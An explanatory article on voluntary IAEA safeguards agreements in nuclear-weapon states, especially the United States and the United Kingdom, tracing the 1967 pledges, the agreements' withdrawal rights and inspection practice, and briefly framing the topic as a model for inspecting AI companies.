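# Voluntary IAEA inspection of civilian nuclear sites in nuclear-weapon states, and what it suggests for AI

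## Nuclear safeguards and the 1967 offers by the United States and Britain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody takes their uranium or plutonium for weapons. Nearly every country must accept these inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The treaty does not require them of the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), but each of the five has signed a "voluntary offer agreement" with the IAEA. The state offers some or all of its civilian facilities, many of them commercial power stations and fuel plants, but no military sites, and the IAEA chooses which of those facilities to inspect.

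Governments may one day face a similar choice over artificial intelligence (AI). An international agreement could send inspectors to the companies that run AI models and data centres but exempt military and intelligence systems. To judge whether such an agreement would be worth having, it helps to know how the nuclear version has worked, including what the inspectors check and what the five states promised.

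### What safeguards check

The IAEA calls its accounting checks, seals, cameras and inspections "safeguards". Together they resemble a financial audit, but of nuclear material. Safeguards specialists Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) describe the process in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*. A state first sets up a national accounting system, then declares how much nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and every later change. It also answers a questionnaire about the design of each facility, and inspectors visit to confirm the answers.

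The state and the IAEA then divide the facility into one or more "material balance areas", zones in which the operator measures everything that enters or leaves. Every so often the operator also measures everything inside, which gives a physical inventory. For the period between two physical inventories the sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

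Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, takes in 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If the operator finds 548 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, so the missing 2 kg does not prove theft, and the IAEA gives the figure with its limits of accuracy. The error becomes a serious problem at very large plants, because one per cent of 800 kg of plutonium is 8 kg, enough for a bomb. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that accounting cannot reveal the loss of one bomb's worth over a year at the largest reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel.

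The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel. These figures allow for manufacturing losses and are not critical masses. The IAEA also sets a deadline for detecting the diversion of each material: one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The deadlines reflect how long a state would need to convert the material into a form usable in weapons, on the pessimistic assumption that it already had a hidden plant to do so.

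Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor fuel between visits. Once they have counted the fuel in a container and sealed it, they don't have to measure it all again if the seal is unbroken. A camera above a storage pond shows whether anyone has moved the fuel. On routine visits, inspectors audit the records, count and measure items, and take samples for laboratory analysis, but they may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant. They make separate visits to check a state's first declaration, or to follow up when the state's information is inadequate.

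IAEA inspectors look for anomalies, such as a missing fuel assembly or an imbalance in the accounts, and ask the state to explain them. They are not expected to catch someone in the act of removing plutonium. The IAEA also does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, because "diversion", the violation that safeguards exist to detect in most countries, covers removal for unknown purposes as well as removal for weapons.

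### Why the treaty requires them only of some states

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five of its 191 parties meet this definition (Liou, *Legally bound*, IAEA, 2022). The other 186 promise in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can verify the promise. The resulting contract between a state and the IAEA is called a "comprehensive safeguards agreement".

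The five made no such promise, so the IAEA had none to verify. None of them breaks Article II by moving plutonium from a power station to a weapons plant. The treaty does give them other duties, such as not transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and negotiating in good faith on disarmament, but Article III does not require inspections on their territory to check on these. There was also a political reason not to inspect the five. Hibbs (2013) recounts in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* that many of the treaty's advocates wanted above all to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Inspecting countries that already had them would have done little towards that.

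### The complaint of the industrial states

Countries with large civilian nuclear industries and no weapons saw this as a commercial problem. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, names Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community as the objectors in 1967. Their companies would have to keep extra records, put up with interruptions and admit foreign officials to their plants, while American and British competitors would not.

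*IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by von Baeckmann, then an adviser in the IAEA's safeguards department, lists other concerns besides money. These were industrial espionage and the loss of confidentiality for technical information and customer contracts. An inspector has to know how material flows through a plant, and in the 1960s a rival could have learned a good deal from that about a new fuel process or enrichment design.

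The dispute delayed the treaty. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left Article III, on safeguards, blank. Attempts to amend the text to require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections failed, and by the end of the year the issue had become a serious obstacle to acceptance by the industrial countries.

### The pledges of December 1967

President Lyndon Johnson answered the complaint on 2 December 1967, in a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. He said the United States was not asking others to accept safeguards it would refuse for itself. Once safeguards took effect under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Two days later the British Minister of State for Foreign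 Affairs told the House of Commons that Britain would offer similar access, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only".

Both offers were broad, but they would take effect only when the non-nuclear states had safeguards of their own. The exceptions for "national security" were also open to interpretation, because one reactor can supply both a power grid and a weapons programme. The later American agreement let the United States alone decide which sites qualified. Johnson had promised to share the burden of inspection, but the American offer did not restrict what the United States could do with its material, including using civilian plutonium in bombs.

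The number of facilities covered by the offers soon became a problem. In 1970 the IAEA's governing board set up a committee of nearly 50 states to draft the new safeguards agreements. Its members realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states put together, so inspecting everything would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed that the IAEA fully inspect only those American and British plants that had an advanced design or mattered in international competition, and do less at the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the proposal. Von Baeckmann records a suggestion that this would take a third to a fifth of the effort needed for full coverage, a level that the IAEA never reached in practice.

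As a compromise, the countries that had complained about unequal treatment accepted inspection of a sample of plants, provided that it included their competitors' newest ones. This condition suggests that they were more worried about losing reactor orders than about the American arsenal.

Formal agreements took another decade or more. The United States signed its agreement on 18 November 1977 and brought it into force three years later, after the Senate approved it. France, the Soviet Union and China, which had made no pledge in 1967, later made offers too. The table gives the dates and the numbers of the IAEA information circulars (INFCIRCs) that contain the texts. These details come from the IAEA's status list, *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), except those for Britain's first agreement, which come from von Baeckmann.

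| State | In force | IAEA document |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9 December 1980 | INFCIRC/288 |
| France | 12 September 1981 | INFCIRC/290 |
| Russia (concluded by the Soviet Union) | 10 June 1985 | INFCIRC/327 |
| China | 18 September 1989 | INFCIRC/369 |
| United Kingdom | 31 December 2020, replacing an agreement of August 1978 | INFCIRC/951, replacing INFCIRC/263 |

### How a voluntary offer agreement works

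The five agreements differ in how much each state offers for inspection, but they share a framework that the IAEA took from its model agreement for states without nuclear weapons. The American agreement is an example of the steps in this framework.

The United States gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national security significance, and these become "eligible" for inspection. The list at first had more than 200 sites. The United States alone decides which facilities are on it and may add or remove one at any time.

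The IAEA then chooses facilities from the list, and the state has no say in the choice. An eligible facility that the IAEA chooses becomes a "selected" one. The IAEA can choose as few as it likes, but it must take into account the American government's duty to treat similar companies alike. Otherwise, a fuel manufacturer under constant inspection could complain about its domestic rivals as Japan had complained about American industry. Von Baeckmann explains that the IAEA addressed this by rotating inspections among similar plants where it could.

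Once the IAEA selects a plant, the government supplies design information covering the plant's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and the operator's methods of measuring and recording that material. Several clauses address the old fear of espionage. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum it needs. If the government considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to study it on American premises without taking a copy away. The government can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in the process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without observing the step itself.

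Next, the two sides negotiate detailed rules for the plant, which the IAEA calls a "facility attachment". These set the strategic points, the records and the use of seals and instruments. The agreement sets a target of 90 days for bringing them into force. Once the IAEA has selected the plant, it may start ad hoc inspections while the rules are still being negotiated.

After that the routine is much the same as in a state without nuclear weapons. The government reports changes in inventory within 30 days of the end of each month, and the IAEA checks the reports against the plant's records and its own measurements. Each year, routine inspections of a reactor may take at most one sixth of one inspector's working year. Inspectors normally give a week's notice, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, but they may make some visits unannounced. The United States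 can reject individual inspectors, though the IAEA's board may take up the matter if repeated refusals hinder inspections.

Article 3 requires the IAEA to use the same procedures in a selected American plant as in a similar plant in a state without nuclear weapons. Without that rule, the offer would not have served its purpose, because companies in Japan and West Germany wanted their competitors to bear the same burden.

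The last step is removal from safeguards, which has no equivalent in a comprehensive agreement. Under Article 12, the United States may withdraw material from a selected facility and send it to a place that is not on the list, including a military one. It must notify the IAEA beforehand, but it needs no permission and the article does not require a reason. Safeguards on the material end when it is withdrawn. Article 34 similarly lets the government take a whole selected facility off the list, with a notice that gives the date and the amount of material inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it can skip the advance notice.

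### Verifying non-withdrawal instead of non-diversion

An inspector would find much the same seals, ledgers and measuring points in a selected American plant as in a Japanese one, but the IAEA can draw different conclusions from them. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for comprehensive agreements, gives the aim as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or to unknown purposes. The American agreement uses most of the same wording, but instead of diversion, inspectors are to detect the withdrawal of material "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement".

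If a non-nuclear state moves 8 kg of plutonium from a store selected for inspection to a weapons workshop, that is diversion, and it breaches both the state's safeguards agreement and the treaty. The United States has the right to do the same after sending a notice. If it sends no notice, it breaches its agreement, but only by failing to give notice, because it may lawfully use the plutonium in a bomb either way.

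Articles 3 and 12 together leave a gap even in the notice requirement. The government must announce a withdrawal when material leaves a selected facility for somewhere off the list of eligible facilities. It need not announce a transfer to an eligible facility that the IAEA has not selected, and material there is no longer under safeguards. The government could then send the material on to a military site without telling the IAEA. The IAEA would see the first move in the monthly accounts but would have no right under these articles to hear of the second. Whether or not anyone has used this route, the agreement does not follow material once it has left the selected facilities.

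Some non-nuclear states want nuclear material for a military use that the treaty permits, such as submarine fuel, and paragraph 14 of the model agreement provides for this. The state must tell the IAEA, agree an arrangement with it, promise not to use the material for weapons while safeguards are suspended, and put it back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use. A nuclear-weapon state that withdraws material under a voluntary offer has made no promise to keep it out of weapons.

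The aims of inspection differ just as much. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists three general objectives for a state with a comprehensive agreement, which are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For a state with a voluntary offer, the only objective is to detect improper withdrawal of material from the selected facilities. The IAEA does not try to establish whether that state's declarations are complete, and completeness would mean little because the state may lawfully leave a whole weapons industry off the list.

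The threshold for enforcement also differs. In a non-nuclear state, the IAEA's board can act, and if necessary go to the United Nations Security Council, once it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has been diverted. In the American case, the board must first determine that the United States has failed to comply with the agreement, then give it reasonable time to correct the failure. If a complaint reached the Security Council, the United States would veto action on it.

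These terms fit the purpose of the American agreement, which its preamble gives as encouraging other countries to join the treaty by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. Treating companies equally requires actual inspections at their plants, and the agreement provides for them. Equal treatment does not require the government to give up the use of the material, and no government offered to do so in 1967.

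The IAEA's published findings include the same reservation each year. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded for 2024 that nuclear material in the selected facilities of the five states had remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. This conclusion does not specify how much material was withdrawn or how much remained.

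## The United States: a long list and few inspections

The United States offers the IAEA many more sites than the IAEA selects. In 2026 the list of eligible facilities included 256 licensees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA had selected four of them, according to the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*. The same four were the only licensees selected in 2020, when they sent the IAEA accounts of their nuclear material but had no routine inspections.

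### What the articles allow

The American agreement, INFCIRC/288, puts Johnson's 1967 pledge into legal form. In Article 1(a), the United States agrees to permit safeguards on nuclear material in all its facilities except those "associated with activities with direct national security significance". This exclusion is broader than Johnson's, which covered only the activities themselves. American regulations go slightly further and exclude facilities associated with "activities or information" of that kind. The agreement defines 19 terms, including "batch" and "strategic point", but does not define "direct national security significance".

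Article 1(b) in effect leaves the meaning of the phrase to the United States, which may change the list "as it deems appropriate". Article 21 allows either side to take a dispute about the agreement to three arbitrators, but they would have little to decide about the contents of the list, because the text leaves those to American judgement. The right to withdraw material comes from Article 1(c).

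Article 2(a) gives the IAEA the right to apply safeguards at every facility outside the national security exclusion, but Article 2(b) requires it to choose from the current list. If the United States leaves a purely civilian plant off the list, the IAEA cannot select it.

The United States also has some influence after the list is drawn up. Under Article 2(c), it and the IAEA must agree on how the agency will take account of the government's duty to treat similar companies alike. The government can ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are focusing too much on particular plants. The IAEA can drop a selected facility at any time.

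Under the agreement's preamble, the IAEA should spend no more on the agreement than its purpose requires, which helps to explain why inspections are few. That purpose was to reassure foreign competitors. The agreement lasts as long as the United States belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but either side may ask for changes to keep it consistent with its original purpose. If they cannot agree on the changes, either may end the agreement on six months' notice.

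### Who draws up the list

Several parts of the American government share the work. When the Senate approved the agreement in 1980, it asked the president to set up a group where the agencies involved could settle policy. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says that the State Department chaired this group, and that the American ambassador to the IAEA has chaired its successor since 1994. The NRC prepares the part of the list that covers its licensees, and the Department of Energy's eligible sites make up the rest. The Secretary of State or a deputy then submits the list to Congress, which can disapprove it.

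Updating the list can be slow. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reports that there were no changes to the NRC's part of the list in 2008, 2014 or 2017, and that the update for 2019 was still awaiting approval in December 2020.

The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) contains the commercial and university part of the list. It has 249 entries, which divide as follows.

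| Type of facility | Entries |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 |
| Power reactors planned or under construction | 12 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 |
| Separate stores for used fuel | 75 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 4 |
| Uranium conversion plants | 3 |
| Enrichment plants | 1 |
| Other | 11 |

The total makes the offer look larger than it is. Nearly a third of the entries are stores for used fuel, most of them next to reactors that have their own entries. Construction had not begun on six of the planned reactors, and three of the university reactors have an output of five watts. The fuel fabrication plants and the enrichment plant matter most to a foreign manufacturer worried about American competition.

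The national security exclusion can also cover part of a commercial site. Westinghouse's fuel factory in South Carolina is on the list "excluding areas associated with the TPBAR project", which produces rods for making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear warheads. (The Watts Bar power reactors in Tennessee, where the government irradiates such rods, are listed without any such exclusion.) The entry for Global Nuclear Fuel's factory in North Carolina excludes its work on laser enrichment. Listing part of a site opens more to the IAEA than the agreement requires, since Article 1 would let the government leave out the whole facility. But inspectors at a listed plant may have no right to enter some parts of it.

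### How the agreement binds private companies

The United States signed the agreement, but private companies own most of the plants on the NRC's list. The NRC passes the obligation on to them through Part 75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 75). The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, has the current text under *Part 75—Safeguards on Nuclear Material*.

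The rules apply to everyone with an NRC licence, but most duties begin only when the NRC notifies a company in writing that the IAEA has selected its plant. The company may comment on the detailed rules for the plant before the government agrees to them. The NRC then writes the requirements into the plant's operating licence, by order if the company objects. The NRC can go to court for an injunction or a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Companies must therefore comply with an offer that the government made voluntarily. They may apply for exemptions, but in its 2026 estimates the NRC expected no applications in a typical year.

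Part 75 also provides the information the government needs to give notice of withdrawals. A company subject to the agreement must tell the NRC at least 20 days before it prepares nuclear material for shipment to any American destination that is not on the eligible list. The NRC can shorten this period, and very small samples are exempt.

A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, has applied since 2009 and covers more than the selected plants. Under it, about 30 licensees file some 180 reports on subjects such as fuel-cycle research, equipment manufacturing and uranium mining. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) explains that the IAEA may also enter any building on the site of a selected facility at short notice. Environmental samples can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work, but inspectors may take them only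 where the American government authorises it.

### Reporting without inspection

The IAEA can select an American facility in two ways. Selection under the main agreement brings the full set of safeguards, including routine inspections. The other way is through a separate protocol, often called the Reporting Protocol, that took effect at the same time. Under it, the operator supplies design information and regular accounting reports, but the IAEA does not carry out routine inspections.

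The protocol grew out of a proposal by Australia and several other countries that every eligible American facility should carry some of the burden, even if it was never inspected. At first the negotiators favoured making all the unselected plants file design information and accounts, and letting inspectors check the designs on site. The IAEA feared that this would overwhelm its staff. The final text lets the IAEA decide how many plants must report, and the protocol now covers four.

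*IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, a set of slides by Hanks, an NRC safeguards analyst, lists the four facilities. Three are factories that make fuel for power reactors: Westinghouse in Columbia, South Carolina; Framatome in Richland, Washington; and Global Nuclear Fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. The fourth is Urenco USA's enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico. Hanks says the IAEA selected the fuel factories around the 1980s, and that their paperwork had become inconsistent because each had negotiated its own rules. The NRC and the companies later put considerable effort into revising it.

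Reports alone give the IAEA much weaker evidence than inspections do. Its staff can check that a factory's figures add up and compare its reported exports with the receipts that foreign customers declare, but they cannot count the fuel assemblies or weigh the uranium. The protocol provides for visits, and IAEA staff had made one to Urenco USA by 2014, but an occasional visit cannot confirm the monthly accounts.

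### From listing to inspection at Urenco USA

Urenco USA is a good example of the procedure because a foreign competitor would care about the plant. Its centrifuges produce about a third of the enriched uranium that American nuclear power stations need, and no other company enriches uranium commercially in the country, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Urenco USA gets OK to enrich uranium up to 10 percent*.

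Being on the eligible list did not require a plant to send anything to the IAEA, but being selected under the Reporting Protocol did. The operator of a selected plant completes a design information questionnaire, which is the subject of the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Design Information Questionnaire*. If the operator later plans a type of modification named in its licence, it must normally tell the NRC 180 days before work starts.

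The company reports to the American government on a strict timetable, and the government passes the information to the IAEA. The company reports its opening inventory within 20 days of the date set for that inventory, then each shipment by the end of the next working day and each receipt within 10 days. It also sends a full statement within 30 days of starting a physical inventory.

Urenco USA has gone no further than this. If the IAEA selected it for inspection, the company, the NRC and the IAEA would first negotiate a new facility attachment. The IAEA would then announce each visit to the State Department, and the NRC would pass the notice on to the company. Staff at the gate may not admit inspectors until the NRC has confirmed their credentials. If someone arrives unannounced and claims to be from the IAEA, the company must telephone the NRC within an hour.

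An NRC employee must stay with the inspectors throughout the visit, and the company may also send its own staff. The inspectors examine records, watch measurements, take duplicate samples and service their own cameras and instruments. They may not operate any equipment or give orders to the plant's staff.

The IAEA has inspected a centrifuge plant in the United States before. The Department of Energy put its enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, on the list in July 1983, and the IAEA selected it the following month. For two years inspectors made a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. The Department cancelled the project in June 1985 and removed the plant from the list after taking out the nuclear material.

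Companies request the agreement's trade-secret protections through the NRC. When an operator submits information, it can ask the NRC for a special accounting area around a sensitive process, or ask that a confidential document stay in the United States. Where the agreement permits, the NRC can also withhold design information from the IAEA entirely.

During a visit, the government can keep inspectors away from equipment it considers sensitive. The NRC's question-and-answer page, *IAEA Safeguards*, adds that the company must then make a reasonable effort to provide the necessary data by other means. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to other countries, and it may publish summaries only with American consent.

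The IAEA and the company each pay their own costs, except that the IAEA reimburses the company for extra measurements and samples that an inspector requests, and for other extraordinary expenses if the IAEA agreed to them beforehand. In its 2026 filing, the NRC estimated that a selected licensee spends 780 hours a year on accounting for nuclear material and 12 on records of design information. At the NRC's rate of $317 an hour, this comes to about $250,000. That rate is the fee the NRC charges for its own professional staff, so the actual cost to a company may be quite different. The estimate also excludes time spent filling in some of the forms, which the NRC counts elsewhere.

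### What the IAEA has inspected

The IAEA used the agreement more actively in its first years. In early 1981 it selected two commercial power reactors and one fuel factory for inspection, and a year later it put two more fuel factories under the Reporting Protocol. Until 1988 it replaced the inspected sites about every two years with a different factory and two different reactors. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant making fuel for American power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting.

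According to the NRC, the IAEA inspected 13 licensed facilities at various times between 1980 and 2005, though other NRC pages give the total as 12. Six of the 13 were power reactors, five were fuel factories, and two were projects to dilute highly enriched uranium, which is used in some nuclear weapons, into reactor fuel. The IAEA later ended its inspections at all of them. By December 2020 it was inspecting only one site in the United States, a government plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina.

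*IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the NRC written a few years before 2020, counts over 700 inspections since 1981. They took place at about 20 facilities, from a list that by then had about 300, for an average of about 35 inspections per inspected facility. The total includes government sites such as Savannah River, and the paper does not separate them from commercial plants. The total therefore does not show how often inspectors interrupted the work of a private company, which was the burden that Japan and the European countries had complained about.

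The number of selected companies has also fallen. An older NRC estimate projected a rise from six to seven, with 400 hours of record-keeping each. By 2026 there were four, with nearly twice as many hours each. The 2026 filing projects that the IAEA will select one more company over the next three years, but does not name it.

### New reactors and enrichment plants

American companies are developing new types of reactor, and in 2026 the NRC adopted a separate set of licensing rules for them, known as Part 53. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect the new system to cut reviews to 18 months or less. On 30 March 2026 the NRC amended Part 75 so that a plant with a Part 53 licence counts as a facility for safeguards purposes if it may hold more than one "effective kilogram" of nuclear material. For enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight in kilograms multiplied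 by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. One effective kilogram is 400 kg of uranium at 5 per cent enrichment, or 25 kg at 20 per cent.

The amendment ensures that a new reactor's licence type does not exempt it from Part 75. The government still decides whether to put the reactor on the eligible list, and the IAEA still decides whether to select it from that list. Part 75 may change again. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists it among the regulations that a proposed rule for very small reactors would amend.

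In September 2025 Urenco received permission to enrich uranium to 10 per cent at its American plant, Urenco USA, and in December it completed a first run at 8.5 per cent. INFCIRC/288 has stricter terms for plants that handle uranium above 5 per cent. The plant currently only sends reports, but if the IAEA selected it for inspection, the agency could now give 24 hours' notice of a routine visit instead of a week. The annual limit on routine inspection would be at least 450 inspector-days, compared with 50 for a power reactor.

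The American Centrifuge Plant in Ohio is a more troubling case. The NRC licensed this commercial project in 2007 for about 11,500 centrifuges, yet the 2018 list does not include it. The omission can't be explained by the plant being unfinished, because the same list includes reactors on which construction had not begun. There may be a sound security reason, or the agencies may not have proposed the plant. Other countries cannot tell which, because the list gives no reason and the agreement does not require the United States to provide one.

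### Has the United States kept Johnson's promise?

Johnson promised to permit inspection, and on the whole the United States has done so. Its list of facilities open to inspection covers nearly all of its commercial nuclear industry. Inspections at licensed plants fell mainly because of the IAEA's own choices, which the agreement's preamble encouraged by calling for economy. The industrial countries had themselves accepted inspection of a sample of plants instead of all of them.

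The choice of plants is also better than one would expect from "four out of 256". In 1976 the IAEA's director general told its governing board that he would favour plants of advanced design and plants that mattered in international competition. The four selected licensees match that description well. On the 2018 list, they are the only enrichment plant and all three operating factories that make fuel for power reactors.

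But Johnson also said that the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards it would refuse for itself, and his audience wanted American companies to carry a similar burden. The offer no longer does much to meet that standard. A centrifuge plant in Germany or the Netherlands must admit inspectors routinely, while Urenco USA submits accounts of its nuclear material. Power companies in Japan must accept inspections at their reactors, but the NRC records none at an American power reactor since 2005. The paperwork is a real burden for the four selected companies, but the other licensees on the list have much lighter duties or none. The foreign officials and interruptions that caused the original complaint have largely disappeared from American commercial plants.

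## The United Kingdom: all civil facilities, with published withdrawals

The United Kingdom has a smaller nuclear industry than the United States but opens more of it to the IAEA. All its listed civil plants, not just the few that the IAEA selects, send in nuclear material accounts and design information. The *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator for civil nuclear sites, also counts 31 IAEA inspections that year, at four facilities on two sites.

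Britain has much the same right as the United States to take material out of safeguards for defence. In 1998 it promised to use that right only for small quantities unsuitable for bombs, and to publish what it took. The promise is a statement of policy and did not change the legal right.

### What the agreement covers

The current terms are in INFCIRC/951, the IAEA's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2021). Article 1 repeats the formula of December 1967, under which Britain accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its facilities, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". Britain gives the IAEA a list of these facilities, or parts of them, and keeps it up to date.

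Britain may remove a facility from its list only for national security reasons, while the American government may change its list as it sees fit. Neither agreement defines national security. In principle the IAEA could challenge a British removal in arbitration, though it would have trouble persuading arbitrators that a government had misjudged its own security needs.

Under Article 76, listed British facilities that the IAEA has not selected for routine inspection must still supply "all information necessary" for safeguards. Inspectors may also visit them to check their designs. Unselected plants in the United States have few duties.

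Article 14 requires Britain to notify the IAEA before withdrawing material from the scope of the agreement, but it sets no minimum notice period and requires no consent. Britain must give notice whether or not the IAEA has selected the plant the material comes from, which avoids the gap in the American agreement's notice requirement. The IAEA could still miss a withdrawal that Britain failed to announce, because it makes routine measurements only at selected facilities.

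As under the American agreement, either side can leave on six months' notice. Under the British agreement, a side can do so if it concludes after consultation that the agreement no longer serves its purpose.

### Euratom's inspectors and Brexit

For more than 40 years, most of the foreign inspectors at British nuclear sites came from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which runs its own safeguards in its member states. Britain joined Euratom in 1973, so its first voluntary offer agreement, INFCIRC/263 of 1978, was with both Euratom and the IAEA. British operators reported to Euratom, which passed their accounts on to the IAEA.

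Euratom made about 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, using about 1,000 person-days, according to the UK government's *The UK's current Nuclear Safeguards Regime* (2017). Its inspectors were at Sellafield, the site in north-west England that holds most of the country's separated plutonium, in three weeks out of four. They visited enrichment plants monthly and some small holders of material only once in several years. By comparison, the IAEA spent about 900 person-days in 1986 on all four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements, according to von Baeckmann. Euratom's inspections were compulsory for every member state, so Britain's voluntary offer to the IAEA rested on a system of inspections it already had to accept.

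Leaving the European Union meant leaving Euratom, so Britain signed a new agreement with the IAEA on 7 June 2018. It took effect at 23:00 on 31 December 2020, when the old one ended. Trade was a strong reason to avoid a gap, because some of Britain's civil nuclear cooperation agreements require IAEA safeguards (Davenport 2021, *UK Finalizes New Safeguards*). Britain could lawfully end its voluntary offer, but its nuclear industry would then struggle to buy from abroad.

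ONR took over the domestic half of Euratom's work. The government wanted a system "as comprehensive and robust" as Euratom's, but the first goal was to meet Britain's international obligations. ONR's witness, Dr Golshan, told a parliamentary committee that this was more achievable at the outset than replicating Euratom, and that the new agreements did not depend on equivalence (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Safeguards Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2017).

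Lowry (2017), in *Written Evidence to the Nuclear Safeguards Bill scrutiny committee*, called the plan self-policing and asked MPs to imagine Iran or North Korea proposing it. The government's own factsheet partly supported him, since it described independence from the country concerned, and international inspectors, as a fundamental principle of safeguards. But the comparison with Iran leaves out the IAEA, which verifies the accounts a country keeps for itself. The weakness of Britain's safeguards is that the IAEA routinely inspects few of its plants.

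In 2025 ONR made 20 on-site inspections, about an eleventh of Euratom's total for 2014. The two totals aren't fully comparable, because some of ONR's inspections examine a plant's whole accounting system. ONR also checked every accounting report that operators submitted, and sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports with about 500,000 lines of data. Those reports covered 67 material balance areas, not counting more than 130 universities, research centres and small businesses with lighter duties. In two inspections and two reviews of accounting plans, ONR found gaps that operators had to correct.

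ONR can therefore catch a careless operator, but it is much less likely to expose a secret withdrawal by its own government. Only foreign inspectors could do that credibly. Euratom used to cover more than 100 British facilities and other holders of material, whereas the IAEA now routinely inspects four facilities. For the others, Brexit replaced regular visits by foreign officials with visits by a British regulator.

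Some technical difficulties also remain after the change of inspectors. ONR is still helping the IAEA understand differences between the records at British sites and the reports the IAEA receives. ONR attributes these differences to converting domestic reports, which follow British regulations, into the format the agreement requires.

Sellafield's operator plans to repackage or treat old cans of plutonium and move them to a newer store, with the treatment plant due to start in 2028. If the IAEA did not select that store, this routine maintenance would gradually remove plutonium from IAEA inspection. Britain and the IAEA have agreed that the store will be selected, so that the present quantity of plutonium stays under IAEA safeguards.

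### The enrichment plant at Capenhurst

The IAEA had selected the centrifuge plant at Capenhurst, in north-west England, by December 1985. A minister told Parliament that the right of withdrawal applied there too (Hansard, 1985). Urenco runs the plant commercially, mainly to produce fuel-grade uranium for power stations.

Centrifuge plants are difficult to inspect because the same machines can make highly enriched uranium for weapons if the operator connects them differently or feeds the product through again. Inspectors need to rule this out, but the operator wants to keep the arrangement and performance of its machines secret from competitors and from countries trying to build their own.

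Inspectors at Capenhurst helped to solve this with a "yes/no" measurement. The centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride gas, which flows between them in pipes, and the test shows whether those pipes contain highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays that pass through metal, so a detector can work from outside the pipe. Because the inspector needs only a yes or a no, the operator reveals less than it would if the inspector recorded exact enrichment levels throughout the plant. Von Baeckmann cites the test as a successful example of new safeguards technology from a nuclear-weapon state.

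The result has limited meaning in Britain, which may lawfully make highly enriched uranium. The method is more useful in a country that has promised not to make nuclear weapons, where finding such uranium in a plant declared for reactor fuel could be evidence of a violation. At Capenhurst, the IAEA could develop the method in a working commercial plant.

In 1986 the IAEA inspected a used fuel pond and a plutonium store in Britain, as well as Capenhurst. In 2017 the facilities it selected for inspection still included Capenhurst and parts of Sellafield. Capenhurst, Urenco's British site, now has a centre of excellence for safeguards and non-proliferation, which ONR helped to establish. Urenco's American plant receives no routine IAEA inspections, so the company has had quite different obligations in two nuclear-weapon states.

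### Reactors and sites with two purposes

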